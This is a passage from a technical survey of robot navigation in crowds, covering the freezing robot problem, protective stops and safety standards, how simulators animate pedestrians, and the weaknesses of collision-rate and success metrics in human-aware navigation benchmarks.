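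The other failure is losing the route after a detour. Take the instruction "go past the sofa and take the second door on the left". If a group of people blocks the way past the sofa, the robot may go around through the dining room and come out beyond the first door. The next door it sees is the second one, but the robot may count it as the first because it hasn't passed any others. During training, the policy saw landmarks in the order the instruction named them, so it had little need to keep track of doors it hadn't seen. The detour also takes the robot to places the expert never visited.

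Crowds can also make a robot lose its position on the map. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) describes how errors in a robot's position estimate build up until it can no longer locate itself. Normally the robot corrects the estimate by recognising fixed landmarks, but a dense crowd may hide all of them. The robot then has to choose where to drive and where to point its camera to find a landmark again. A policy trained in an empty scan gets no practice at this because no crowd ever hides the landmarks.

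### The freezing robot problem

A robot can also fail around people by not moving. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the freezing robot problem, in which the planner rates every forward path as unsafe once the surroundings become complex enough, and the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres. Trautman's thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013), points out that a workable path typically exists.

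Researchers first noticed this problem in planners that do predict how people move. According to *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017), nearly every system built before 2010 for navigating among people predicted their movements first and then chose an action. Research in this area goes back to museum guide robots of the 1990s, such as RHINO in Bonn and MINERVA at the Smithsonian.

A planner of this type predicts each person's path, blocks off every place where that person might be, and searches for a way through the remaining space. The blocked areas grow quickly because predictions become less certain further ahead. For example, two people in a corridor 3 m wide might each block 0.6 m now, with uncertainty adding 0.4 m on either side of each person for every second of prediction. One second ahead, they block a total of 2.8 m. The remaining 0.2 m is too narrow for a robot, so the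 planner stops it, even though both people may keep to their own side.

Trautman and Krause argue that better prediction won't solve the problem, because prediction errors and uncertainty have little to do with it. For example, four people walk side by side down a corridor towards the robot, with gaps of 30 cm between them. The planner predicts exactly where each of them would walk if the robot weren't there, and those paths leave no room for the robot. In practice, two of the four would move apart when the robot came near, but the planner can't make use of this because it treats their paths as fixed. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* also concludes that, even with perfect prediction of each individual, a robot that doesn't account for cooperation still makes highly evasive manoeuvres.

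The solution that Trautman's group developed is to predict the robot's path and the people's paths together. In simplified form:

p(r, h | z) ∝ ψ(r, h) · p(r | z) · p(h | z)

Here r is the robot's path, h is the people's paths, and z is everything the robot has observed so far. The last two factors give the probability of each path on its own and come from Gaussian processes, which assign probabilities to whole curves. The factor ψ is close to 0 for combinations of paths in which the robot and a person come too near each other, and close to 1 for the rest. If ψ were always 1, the people's paths would not depend on the robot's, and the planner would again predict first and act afterwards. With ψ included, the most probable combination can be one in which the robot drives on and one person shifts 20 cm to the left. The robot then follows its own path from that combination.

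*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues) extended the model so that each person can have several possible goals and take varying amounts of time to reach them. Its 488 robot runs in dense crowds tested whether cooperation improves navigation. That is a large number for experiments of this kind, and it provides better evidence than a few demonstrations would.

The weakness of this method is that the robot depends on people making room for it. A toddler or someone looking at a phone may not, so the robot has to keep checking whether the person is stepping aside as expected and be able to stop if they aren't.

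*Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) steers the robot away from places where it might freeze. The method predicts where pedestrians are heading and marks out a potential freezing zone, where the robot would probably get stuck or be in the way. The robot then changes its velocity just enough to avoid that zone. The method also limits how sharply the robot can turn, because a sudden turn would swing the camera away from nearby obstacles. In difficult scenarios, the paper reports over 80% less freezing and up to 50% more success than earlier methods.

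A full hallway has no free space for a detour. *CoMet* (2021) handles this case by estimating each group's cohesion, or how closely its members belong together. The robot goes around groups if it can do so by changing direction. Otherwise, it passes through the group with the lowest cohesion. Strangers standing near each other are more likely to let a robot through than a couple in conversation, but this fallback again relies on people moving aside.

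A policy trained in static scans may freeze in a way similar to what Trautman and Krause describe, but not for the reason they give, because it makes no predictions. If it treats a person as part of the building, it allows for even less cooperation than the old planners did, since a wall never moves aside. It then treats a person standing in a narrow hallway as a dead end, and the robot turns back or rotates on the spot.

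So far the evidence points more to collisions than to freezing. In SONG's easy episodes, collisions ended at least three quarters of each of the four policies' runs, and timeouts ended at most 2%. This does not rule out freezing, because SONG's pedestrians keep to their paths whatever the robot does. If a robot froze in front of a pedestrian, the pedestrian would walk into it and the simulator would record a collision.

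### Whether depth sensing makes a person just another obstacle

One objection to the whole argument is that a robot doesn't need to understand people, because a depth camera measures the distance to obstacles of any kind and a policy that avoids sofas will also avoid legs.

Whether a robot can treat a moving person as a series of fixed obstacles depends on how old each image is by the time the robot has acted on it. A person walking at 1.0 m/s moves 10 cm in a tenth of a second, which a small safety margin can absorb, but 2 m in two seconds, which no practical margin covers. A robot that replans ten times a second can therefore treat slow walkers this way, but one that runs a large model for every step can't.

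Depth images also contain distances but not speeds. To work out a person's speed, a policy has to compare two images and subtract the change caused by the robot's own movement. In a static scan only the robot moves, so the result is always zero, apart from errors, and learning to do this subtraction doesn't improve the policy's performance in training.

Dong's group tested how much depth helps by switching off sensors in two agents. Both had trained with simulated people, an advantage over agents trained in empty scans. The collision rate is roughly the share of episodes affected by people in which the agent collided.

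| Agent | Sensors | Collisions per episode | Collision rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVBert | colour only | 4.97 | 53% | 15% |
| BEVBert | depth only | 4.73 | 53% | 20% |
| BEVBert | colour and depth | 4.71 | 55% | 21% |
| ETPNav | colour only | 7.44 | 65% | 13% |
| ETPNav | depth only | 7.23 | 65% | 16% |
| ETPNav | colour and depth | 6.94 | 58% | 17% |

Adding depth to colour raised the success rate by 6 points for BEVBert and 4 for ETPNav, which is a large gain for agents that succeed so rarely. But it lowered the number of collisions by only 5% and 7%, and the agents still collided in more than half of the affected episodes. Dong and colleagues conclude that either sensor consistently reduces collisions, although BEVBert's collision rate was slightly higher with both. They also found fewer collisions when they replaced the people with cylinders, which suggests that a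 person is not just another obstacle for these agents.

The results from SONG are consistent with this. One of the four policies, iPlanner, plans from depth images alone. Huang's group describes it as optimised for avoiding moving obstacles, but it still hit people in 45% of the easy episodes. In a separate test without people, it failed in 77% of episodes, nearly always by hitting a fixed obstacle. So part of its problem is unrelated to people, and training in static scans should have prevented that part.

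For comparison, five human operators steered the same simulated robot using only colour images and the relative position of the goal. They hit people in 2.5% of the easy episodes and reached the goal in 95.5%. They had no depth sensor, so the policies' high collision rates can't be due to a lack of distance measurements. The operators knew what a walking person was likely to do next, but they still hit people in 18.5% of the hard episodes, probably in part because these pedestrians never make room.

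### What a protective stop prevents and what it costs

Another objection is that the policy needn't be safe, because a separate system can make the robot safe. A protective stop halts the robot whenever a sensor detects something within a set distance, whatever the policy has commanded. Engineers can test such a system on its own, much more easily than they can test a neural network.

The relevant international standard is ISO 13482. Its first edition, published in 2014, covers personal care robots. The second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. It may have been published since, because a webinar page from the certification company Intertek, *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, already refers to "EN ISO 13482:2026".

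An earlier public draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), covers service robots that travel at up to 20 km/h, but not toys, medical devices or industrial robots. Besides stopping, it has separate clauses on collisions, autonomous decisions, navigation, speed control and the sensing of objects. Manufacturers can depart from the specified measures if a risk assessment supports it. The draft cites an older standard on how fast people approach machinery, with a note that its figures may not suit elderly people and children. A stopping distance worked out for factory staff may therefore be wrong for a home.

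The distance that a stop needs follows from the speeds. Suppose the robot in the earlier example takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 1 m/s²:

robot's travel = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5² / (2 × 1) ≈ 0.23 m

Braking takes another 0.5 seconds, so the whole stop lasts 0.7 seconds, during which the person walks 0.7 m. The system has to trigger when the gap is about 0.93 m for the robot to stop before they meet. This is possible even when the person first appears 2 m away, which is too close for the same robot to steer clear. Stopping therefore prevents the most serious outcome, the robot driving into somebody.

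It can't prevent a person from walking into the robot or tripping over it. It also fails if the sensor doesn't cover the person's direction of approach, such as the 63 degrees in the crossing example.

The main drawback is that the robot stops very often. In a corridor 1.5 m wide, a person and a small robot can leave at most about 0.7 m between them as they pass. If the robot halts whenever someone comes within a trigger distance of 0.93 m on any side, it stops at every encounter there. If the sensor covers only the area straight ahead, the robot stops less often but misses people who approach from the side. Slowing to 0.2 m/s reduces the trigger distance to 0.46 m, so the robot and a person can pass without a stop, but each trip takes two and a half times as long.

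Stopping can also cause the freezing that Trautman and Krause set out to fix. If two people are chatting in a doorway, the robot waits until they leave, and if it has stopped in the doorway, it blocks everyone else. The 2024 draft mainly covers human safety, so a robot could in principle meet its requirements and still rarely reach its destination.

A protective stop also doesn't teach the policy what to do next. In training, a forward command always moved the agent unless something solid was in the way. When the protective system overrides the command, the policy receives an unchanged image for a reason it never encountered in training. It may command "forward" again, which does no harm while the stop holds, or it may turn away as if it had reached a wall and lose its route. Developers can add a rule that makes the policy wait and then look again, but someone has to design that rule and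 test it with moving people.

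## How simulators put people into a scan

To test a robot among moving people in simulation, developers first have to create the people. They choose what each person looks like, how the limbs move, where the person walks, and whether the robot's presence changes any of this. In the rule s′ = f(s, a, h), h stands for the people's movements. A non-reactive pedestrian follows a fixed path, so h depends only on time:

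h(t) = path(t)

A reactive pedestrian's next position also depends on the robot:

h(t + 1) = g(h(t), robot(t))

The difference between the rules appears only when the robot gets in somebody's way, so a video of the crowd without a robot can't show which rule a simulator uses.

### Looped body animations

The two human-aware instruction-following benchmarks loop short animations of people. For the earlier one, HA3D, Li and colleagues wrote 145 descriptions of indoor activities, such as pacing while on the phone. A text-to-motion generator turned each description into three animations of 120 frames, which last 7.5 seconds each at 16 frames a second. In each frame, a body model called SMPL converts 10 numbers for the person's build and 72 for the pose into 6,890 points on the skin. The number of people in a building is its floor area divided by 67 m², rounded up, so a 250 m² house gets four.

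Dong and colleagues checked these animations for the successor benchmark, HA-VLN 2.0, and found that more than half didn't match their descriptions. They kept 172 and built a new set of 486. To place a person, they pair the activity with a suitable object, such as a television for somebody cheering at a match, and search for the position p with the lowest cost:

cost(p) = distance from p to the object + penalties

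The penalties apply if the person stands more than 1 m from the chosen object, less than 1 m from any other object, or outside the room. Annotators then looked at each figure through nine virtual cameras and moved it if, for example, an arm passed through a table. This produced 529 people. Language models generated suggestions for others to join them, and the annotators checked these in four rounds. The final set has 910 people in 90 buildings, including groups of up to four.

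During an episode, a timer adds a refresh signal to a queue at regular intervals. Just before the agent observes the scene, the simulator works through the queue and advances every animation by one frame per signal:

frame = (signals processed) mod 120

The animation returns to frame 0 after frame 119, so a person who doesn't end where they began jumps back to the start. This procedure doesn't use the robot's position, so the people don't react to the robot. A robot that stops in the path of someone pacing back and forth will be in the way again on the next loop.

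The timer runs on the computer's clock rather than the agent's actions, so people move further between two views if the policy is slow. This is realistic, but the same policy may also meet different situations on a faster computer. The queue holds at most 120 signals, exactly one loop, so if a policy takes longer than a loop to choose its next action, the published procedure returns everyone to roughly the pose in which the agent last saw them.

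### How far the looped people travel

Dong and colleagues report how far the moving people in HA-VLN 2.0 travel.

| Distance travelled | Share of moving people |
|---|---|
| up to 0.5 m | 22.4% |
| 0.5 to 1 m | 37.3% |
| 1 to 1.5 m | 25.0% |
| 1.5 to 2 m | 11.6% |
| more than 2 m | 3.7% |

About 85% of the simulated people travel 1.5 m or less. If the loops play at the same rate as in HA3D, a person who covers 1.5 m averages 0.2 m/s, far below an ordinary walking pace. Hardly any of them cross a room, though Dong's group describes the distances as a wide range.

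This limits the encounters the benchmark can test. In the earlier head-on example, a person walking at 1.0 m/s who starts 2 m from the robot covers about 1.3 m before they meet. Some people in HA-VLN 2.0 walk that far, but very few could approach along a corridor from 4 m away, where prediction starts to help. The benchmark can test whether an agent notices an occupied patch of floor and finds a way past it, but it is a poor test of following a slow walker or meeting somebody halfway down a long hallway. People's movements also intersect only 35.5% of the routes.

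### Planned walks between goals

For longer walks, a simulator can give each person a destination and let a path planner find the way. *Habitat 3.0* (Puig, Undersander and colleagues, 2023) does this for its automated people. The planner divides the shortest route into straight stretches. At each corner the person turns on the spot, then moves forward while the simulator repeats one walking cycle from a motion-capture recording. The simulator stores 12 bodies, each with a skeleton that handles contact with the building and a skin stretched over it for appearance. Storing the bodies in advance loses some detail where the skin should change shape, but the simulator runs almost as fast with a person and a robot as with two robots. The buildings are synthetic homes, not scans.

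In the platform's social navigation task, a robot must find a person and then follow them at a distance of 1 to 2 m. The person walks the shortest path to one random point after another, whatever the robot does. If they reach a point in a narrow hallway and turn round, they will walk straight at the robot behind them. This probably partly explains why a hand-written controller that had the map, knew where the person was, and backed away whenever the gap fell below 1.5 m still hit the person in about half the episodes.

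Gong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *From Cognition to Precognition*, added people walking planned routes to real scans. Their Social-HM3D dataset has 844 scanned buildings with up to six people in each, and *SocialNav-Map* (2025) reports that the dataset contains 1,087 episodes. Each person alternates between walking and standing still, and has two goals inside the area the robot will cross, which makes meetings more likely. The number of people depends on floor area, so that small flats don't become impassable.

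The simulated people walk at 0.8 to 1.2 times the robot's speed. This keeps the encounters balanced, but it means that a robot limited to 0.5 m/s would meet people walking at only 0.4 to 0.6 m/s. In a real office, people would walk at their usual pace and overtake it.

HabiCrowd puts far more people into its 480 scanned buildings, up to 40 according to Gong's comparison of datasets. Its figures have no walking animation, so they glide. This may not matter much for a planner that works from a laser scan, but a policy that recognises pedestrians by their moving legs loses a cue it would have in reality. Gong and colleagues group HabiCrowd with datasets that use random walks or repetitive movements, while Huang and colleagues list its people as walking to manually set goals. Either way, it is better suited to testing how a robot copes with dense crowds than to testing whether it can anticipate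 one person's next move.

### Reciprocal collision avoidance

Planned routes cross, so the people who walk them need a rule for not bumping into one another. Social-HM3D uses optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), an algorithm published in 2011. For each pair of agents, ORCA checks whether their current velocities lead to a collision within the next few seconds. If they do, it finds u, the smallest change in relative velocity that prevents the collision, and gives each agent half of it:

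v_A → v_A + u/2
v_B → v_B − u/2

The two changes add up to u. With several neighbours, each one rules out some velocities, and the agent takes the remaining velocity closest to the one it would have had alone.

Suppose a person and a robot move straight towards each other, each at 1.0 m/s, from 4 m apart. The person has a radius of 0.30 m and the robot 0.25 m, the values Gong's group uses. They will draw level in 2 seconds, and by then their centres must be 0.55 m apart sideways. The smallest change in relative velocity that achieves this is about 0.275 m/s, nearly all of it sideways. Each therefore veers to its right at about 0.14 m/s and has moved 0.275 m sideways when they draw level, just enough to clear the other.

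If the person keeps walking straight and only the robot applies the rule, the robot's first correction produces half the necessary separation. Each later update halves the remaining shortfall. With an update every half second, the robot is still about 3 cm short when the two are side by side, and they touch. With ten updates a second, the shortfall drops below a millimetre within the first second. But this works only if the robot can move sideways immediately, and many robots have to turn first.

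So it matters whether the people in Social-HM3D apply the rule to the robot or only to each other. Gong and colleagues state that people avoid one another with ORCA, and they list the absence of yielding among the benchmark's limitations. One of their experiments also suggests that people don't avoid the robot. Even when the robot used ORCA and had everyone's exact position and velocity, it had a 47.5% collision rate with people. That rate should have been much lower if the people had been doing their half of the avoiding. This isn't proof, because ORCA assumes unrestricted movement and the robot also had to avoid walls.

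ORCA walkers can show whether a robot copes with people who move smoothly around each other. Each walker knows the others' exact velocities and follows the same rule, so the walkers can't reproduce what happens when two people step to the same side, stop, and step back together. A robot in a real corridor may well encounter or cause that situation.

### Social forces

Another classic method treats a pedestrian as a body under the influence of forces. The goal attracts, while other people and walls repel. In a simple version, the pedestrian's acceleration is

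dv/dt = (v* − v)/τ + Σ A · exp(−g/B) · n

Here v is the current velocity, v* is the desired velocity towards the goal, and τ is the time the pedestrian takes to adjust. The sum runs over everything nearby. For each item, g is the gap to it, n is the direction pointing away from it, A sets the strength of the repulsion, and B sets its range. The pedestrians react to the robot only if the developer includes it in the sum; otherwise, they avoid each other but walk as if the robot weren't there.

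The constants determine how strongly simulated pedestrians avoid a robot. Suppose a pedestrian wants to walk at 1.0 m/s, with τ = 0.5 s and B = 0.3 m, and a robot is standing directly in the way. When the pedestrian is stationary, the pull toward the goal is 2 m/s². With A = 4 m/s², the repulsion balances that pull at a gap of 0.21 m, so the pedestrian stops there without touching the robot. With A = 2 m/s², the repulsion doesn't reach 2 m/s² until the gap is zero, so the pedestrian walks into the robot, even though the robot does the same thing in both cases.

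These pedestrians also react late. At a gap of 1 m, the stronger setting produces a push of only 0.14 m/s², so the pedestrian hardly slows before the last metre. A real person who sees a robot across a lobby can change course much earlier.

*Demonstrating Arena 5.0* (Shcherbyna, Kästner and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that uses social forces to move simulated people. The characters range from office staff to construction workers, and their animations change with their behaviour. The buildings are generated rather than scanned. The user types a description or uploads a floor plan, language models determine the rooms and their contents, and another generative model arranges the furniture.

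Arena 5.0 can also make people run towards the robot, play with it or block it. HA-VLN 2.0 and Social-HM3D have nothing comparable, and a robot that handles a polite crowd may still get stuck when a child deliberately stands in front of it. A developer can use these scenarios to test whether the robot gets free, but not to estimate how often it will need to.

Some papers claim more realism for social forces than the method supports. *Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations* (2026) has pedestrians follow social forces towards random destinations with natural-looking animations, and claims that this guarantees interactions that closely mirror real ones. The animations make the images more realistic, but they don't affect whether people start to step aside at the right distance.

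### Routes written by a language model

If destinations are chosen at random, simulated people can end up walking from a bookcase to a blank wall. In SONG, Huang and colleagues use a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, to propose more sensible trips. They first prompt the model to turn the list of objects in the scene into a written description of the scene's areas, entrances and likely walkways. They then prompt it to classify pairs of objects as acceptable or unacceptable starting points and destinations. Entering a work area is acceptable, for example, but going from one chair to the chair beside it is not.

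Software then discards trips that the floor plan makes impossible, and a crowd planner turns the rest into paths that keep people from colliding with one another. Another model generates full-body walking for each path, and a correction step reduces foot sliding. The scene and the people are both made of small, soft-edged coloured blobs called 3D Gaussians, which produce images that look more like photographs than those made from a mesh. Of the 500 human figures, 195 come from recordings of real people and took about six hours of computing each. Huang's group reconstructed the other 305 from generated pictures in about two minutes each.

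All this improves the camera images and gives the simulated people plausible reasons to walk somewhere. They still don't respond to the robot, because the simulator stores every path before the episode starts and replays it. SONG's pedestrians ignore the robot completely. Huang's group chose this so that every policy faces the same people on the same paths, and they name reactive pedestrians as a natural next step.

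The same paths don't guarantee the same encounters, though. Huang's group chose the start and goal of some SONG episodes so that a robot driving the planned route at 0.5 m/s passes within a metre of somebody. A robot that pauses for five seconds at the first corner may arrive after that person has gone. A slow policy can therefore appear to navigate well around people because it never encountered them.

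### A live person at the controls

In *Habitat 3.0*, a real person can also control the simulated one, using a keyboard and mouse or virtual reality, while a trained policy controls the robot.

Puig and colleagues tested this with 30 participants on a tidying task, in which a person and a robot put two objects where they belong. Each participant did ten episodes alone and ten with each of two robot policies. With human partners, every episode succeeded. With a mixed group of automated partners, most of them new to the robot, the same two policies had succeeded in about 51% and 72% of episodes. One reason for the gap is that some automated partners only moved one of the two objects, while a person will finish the task. But the researchers also saw participants work out what the robot was doing, change their own plans, and move out of its way. They conclude that their automated partners don't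 accurately capture how people and robots interact.

Automated testing did rank the two policies the same way as testing with people, both on efficiency and on the share of the work the robot did. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because there was only one pair to rank and the difference in the time people needed wasn't statistically significant.

A live participant makes real decisions without risking injury, but the lack of risk also changes those decisions. A person at a keyboard may squeeze past a robot that they would avoid in a real kitchen. The method is also slow. The study needed people to take part in 900 episodes to cover three conditions, while some policies train on half a million episodes.

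### Appearance, motion and reaction compared

| Simulator | Buildings | Bodies and movement | What decides the route | Response to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HA3D | scans | SMPL bodies, 435 generated motions | a 120-frame loop | none |
| HA-VLN 2.0 | scans | SMPL bodies, 486 generated motions | a 120-frame loop | none |
| Habitat 3.0, automated | synthetic homes | 12 bodies, one repeated walking cycle | shortest path to random points | none |
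| Habitat 3.0, live | synthetic homes | the same bodies | a participant | the participant's own |
| HabiCrowd | scans | figures without animation | random walks or set goals, depending on the account | not covered in either comparison |
| Social-HM3D | scans | animated walking | two goals per person, ORCA between people | no yielding |
| Arena 5.0 | generated | animated characters in various roles | social forces and chosen behaviours | can approach or obstruct it |
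| SONG | photorealistic 3D Gaussians | 500 figures, generated walking | language-model trips and a crowd planner | none |

The simulated people's appearance has improved the most, from gliding figures to people reconstructed from recordings. Their motion has improved unevenly. HA-VLN 2.0 includes many activities but little walking, while the people in SONG mostly walk. Their reactions to the robot have changed the least. When a benchmark's description mentions "dynamic humans", the last column is worth checking before relying on its collision rates.

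### People who never yield and people who always do

Fixed paths tend to overstate collisions. Suppose that a robot and a person are on course to collide, that the robot avoids the person unaided with probability c, and that the person makes room with probability y. If the two are independent, the chance of a collision is

(1 − c) · (1 − y)

Take two invented policies, a careful one with c = 0.9 and a careless one with c = 0.5.

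| Share of people who make room | Careful policy collides | Careless policy collides |
|---|---|---|
| none, as in SONG | 10% | 50% |
| 80% | 2% | 10% |
| 98% | 0.2% | 1% |

If four in five real people make room, the non-reactive simulator overstates both collision rates fivefold, but it makes the difference between the policies easy to detect. In the very accommodating crowd of the last row, 100 encounters would typically produce one collision or none with either policy, so the careless robot would look safe. If everyone always yields, even a robot that drives blindly down the middle of the corridor never hits anyone.

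It is optimistic to assume that a person's failure to make room and the robot's failure to avoid that person are independent, because the two tend to coincide. A toddler, for example, is less likely than an adult to make room and is also harder for the robot to avoid. A simulated crowd in which everyone is equally willing to yield would hide these cases.

A non-reactive simulator can underestimate the difficulty of moving around people as well as overestimate it. Real people can make an encounter worse by stepping to the same side as the robot, stopping to look at it, or running up to it, and simulated people on fixed paths do none of this. In HA-VLN 2.0, people never yield, which makes it harder than a real building, but most of them barely travel, which makes it easier. Its collision rates could therefore be higher or lower than the rates with real people.

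Fixed paths can also make a simulator rank policies wrongly. The cooperative planner that Trautman's group developed may rely on a person shifting 20 cm to the left. In SONG nobody shifts, so that planner could hit people whom a more cautious one avoids. It could still be the better planner in a real crowd, getting through where the cautious one would freeze. Running the same policy in both kinds of simulator would be more informative than choosing one, because it would show whether the policy does well only when people yield.

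### Evidence that simulated people move like real ones

The most direct check would start from a recording of people walking near a robot. Researchers would put a simulated person at the same starting point with the same goal, replay the robot's recorded path, and measure how far the simulated walk departs from the real one:

error = (1/T) · Σ |h_sim(t) − h_rec(t)|

The sum runs over T moments in the recording. They would also compare when each person began to turn and how close each came to the robot, because the average error can be small even when someone swerves late.

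The evidence for the newer simulators is less direct. Dong and colleagues had 26 volunteers rate the animations from 1 to 10. They averaged 8.5 for accuracy of motion and 8.1 for how well they suited their surroundings, compared with 6.3 and 5.9 for the HA3D set. These ratings support the claim that the animations look like the activities they depict, such as talking on the phone, but they don't measure how people behave when a robot approaches.

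Of the policies Huang and colleagues tested in SONG, the one trained on more than 100 hours of real-world driving did best, which they take as a sign that SONG's images and pedestrians resemble reality. This is weak evidence about the pedestrians, because the policy's lead in the easy episodes was 2.5 points, or 5 episodes out of 200, and nearly three quarters of its runs ended in collisions with walls or furniture.

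Huang's group mentions 2D simulators that replay recorded walks. The paths are human, but the people in the recording were responding to whoever was around them at the time, so they don't react to the robot under test. *Crowd against the machine* (2021) argues that no simulation can cover everything a crowd might do, especially how it reacts to a robot, and recommends simulation before real tests because it can repeat standard situations. Even a simulator's close match to a recording would be evidence of its accuracy only for the robot in that recording, since people may well give a knee-high quadruped less room than a humanoid as tall as they are.

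## What human-aware scores measure

In an empty scan, an agent succeeds by stopping near the goal. With people in the scene, benchmark designers also have to decide how close an agent may come to a person, how to score a slow brush past someone's shoulder, and what to do when a person blocks the only route. Groups have made different choices, and changing a rule can change a score as much as improving the policy can.

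### Three formulas and ten episodes

Li and colleagues introduced three scores for HA3D, and Dong and colleagues kept them for HA-VLN 2.0. They are the total collision rate (TCR), the collision rate (CR), and a strict version of the success rate (SR):

TCR = (1/L) · Σ (cᵢ − aᵢ)

CR = (1/βL) · Σ min(cᵢ − aᵢ, 1)

SR = (1/L) · Σ [cᵢ − aᵢ = 0, and the agent stopped near the goal]

L is the number of episodes, and cᵢ is the number of collisions with people in episode i. The allowance aᵢ is the number of human activities at points on the route where the agent has no easy way around. β is the share of instructions whose routes people affect. The square bracket is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

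TCR is an average count, so it can be well above 1. An episode with nine collisions counts the same in CR as an episode with one. Ten invented episodes show how the scores work.

| Episode | People affect the route | Collisions c | Allowance a | c − a | Stopped at the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 2 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 3 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 4 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
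| 5 | yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 6 | yes | 3 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 7 | yes | 6 | 0 | 6 | yes |
| 8 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 9 | yes | 0 | 1 | −1 | yes |
| 10 | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |

The differences c − a add up to 8, so TCR is 0.8. For CR, the 2 and the 6 each become 1 and the sum falls to 2. People affect six of the ten routes, so β is 0.6, βL is 6, and CR is 2/6, or 33%. Episodes 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8 meet both conditions for success, so SR is 50%.

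The agent still reached the goal in eight of the ten episodes. An empty scan has no people to hit, so the collision condition always holds and the same agent would score 80% there. Its score can therefore fall from 80% to 50% when people are added, even if it gets lost no more often. Comparing strict SR with an ordinary success rate requires knowing how much of the drop comes from missed goals and how much from collisions in episodes where the agent reached the goal.

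The documentation page *evaluation metrics*, on a personal website, describes an HA-VLN evaluator that reports ordinary success separately from SR. SR records whether the agent met the ordinary success condition without any collision beyond the allowance.

Li's group reports an SR of 100% in both seen and unseen buildings for an expert that always takes the shortest route, but a CR of 22% in the seen buildings and 18% in the unseen ones. This combination is impossible under the printed formula, because an SR of 100% requires every episode to be free of excess collisions. For that expert, SR evidently measures only whether it reached the goal.

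### The allowance for unavoidable encounters

The allowance comes from the discrete setting. Li and colleagues call a viewpoint critical if it shares no neighbour with the next viewpoint on the route. If someone is standing there, the agent can't get past by going through a single other viewpoint. The formula subtracts these encounters because it seems unfair to blame the agent for them. The test is a little generous, since a longer detour may still exist.

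For Airbert, an instruction-following agent that Li's group trained with people present, the subtraction lowered CR from 64% to 52% in seen buildings and from 76% to 69% in unseen ones. The group warns that leaving out critical viewpoints can make agents look more aware of people than they are, but concludes that this is still the fairer way to score them.

In the continuous setting, the subtraction mixes units. Dong and colleagues define c by the time steps the agent spends in collision, while the allowance counts human activities. Suppose being within 1 m of a person counts as a collision, and an agent in a narrow passage walks straight past someone at a distance of 0.5 m. The agent is within 1 m of the person for 1.73 m of its route, or about seven steps of 0.25 m. The allowance removes only one of those steps, so the episode fails because of an encounter the rule was meant to excuse.

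The formulas also give wrong results when an agent has fewer collisions than its allowance. This can easily happen, because the person's animation may carry them out of the way or the agent may take another route. In episode 9, the agent reached the goal without touching anyone, but c − a is −1 rather than 0, so the printed formula doesn't count the episode as a success. The same −1 cancels a real collision from another episode in both TCR and CR.

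An agent that issues STOP at the start of every episode never collides, assuming nobody is near the starting points. The allowances in the ten episodes add up to 3, which gives the agent a TCR of −0.3 and a CR of −50%, better than any agent that moves. Only SR penalizes it, because SR requires reaching the goal.

The repair is simple: replace c − a with zero whenever it is negative. In the ten episodes this gives the following results.

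| Score | Formula as printed | Negative values set to zero | No allowance and no β |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCR | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| CR | 33% | 50% | 40% |
| SR | 50% | 60% | 50% |

The released software may already do this. According to *evaluation metrics*, CR measures how often an episode has at least one collision beyond the allowance, which fits a rule that never gives a negative value. But this description is weaker evidence than the code that produced the published scores, and a group that reimplements the papers' formulas could get different numbers for the same runs.

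### What the divisor β hides

Dividing by βL instead of L makes CR a share of only the episodes that people affect, so adding empty routes to a benchmark doesn't lower agents' CR. A CR of 80% therefore doesn't mean that the agent collided in 80% of all episodes.

In Li's table, an agent with a 60-degree view has a CR of 100% and an SR of 20% in seen buildings. CR therefore can't cover all episodes, because that would leave none in which the agent could have succeeded.

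The published scores also put a limit on β. An episode adds at least as much to the sum in TCR as to the sum in CR, so β · CR can never exceed TCR, and

β ≤ TCR / CR

In Dong's discrete tests in unseen buildings, Airbert has a TCR of 0.30 and a CR of 83%, so β is at most 0.36. This agrees well with HA-VLN 2.0, where people's movements cross 35.5% of routes. At that rate, a CR of 83% means collisions in about 29% of all episodes, not 83%, and nearly always one per episode. The result is still poor, because the agent collided on most of the routes where somebody was in the way.

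β depends on the benchmark too. If people affect twice as many routes in one benchmark as in another, the same CR corresponds to twice as many episodes with a collision. A paper that reports CR without β leaves out half of what a reader needs to recover the count.

### When closeness counts as a collision

A "collision" in these scores needn't involve contact. By default, HA3D records one when the agent comes within 1 m of a person. Dong and colleagues describe more than one rule for HA-VLN 2.0. In their task description, a collision occurs when the agent and a person are within 3 m of each other in the discrete setting, or when their bodies overlap in the continuous one. The appendix that defines the scores sets the threshold at 1 m.

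The thresholds rule out very different amounts of floor around a person standing still. The contact distance below assumes radii of 0.30 m for the person and 0.10 m for the R2R agent.

| Rule | Distance between centres | Floor ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Bodies overlap | 0.4 m | 0.5 m² |
| Within 1 m | 1 m | 3.1 m² |
| Within 3 m | 3 m | 28.3 m² |

If somebody stands in the middle of a corridor 1.8 m wide, the agent can pass with its centre at most 0.8 m from theirs. The 1 m rule counts this as a collision, even though the agent's body clears the person by 40 cm. Under the 3 m rule, just entering a small kitchen while somebody is cooking would count.

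A wide threshold can be reasonable, because people may dislike having a robot 80 cm away. But if a score treats that the same as a robot hitting someone, a developer can't use it to distinguish the two. "Encroachment" would be a better name for the milder case.

The 1 m rule can also penalize an agent for waiting. If an agent turns in place within 1 m of someone while waiting for them to clear a doorway, each turn counts as another collision.

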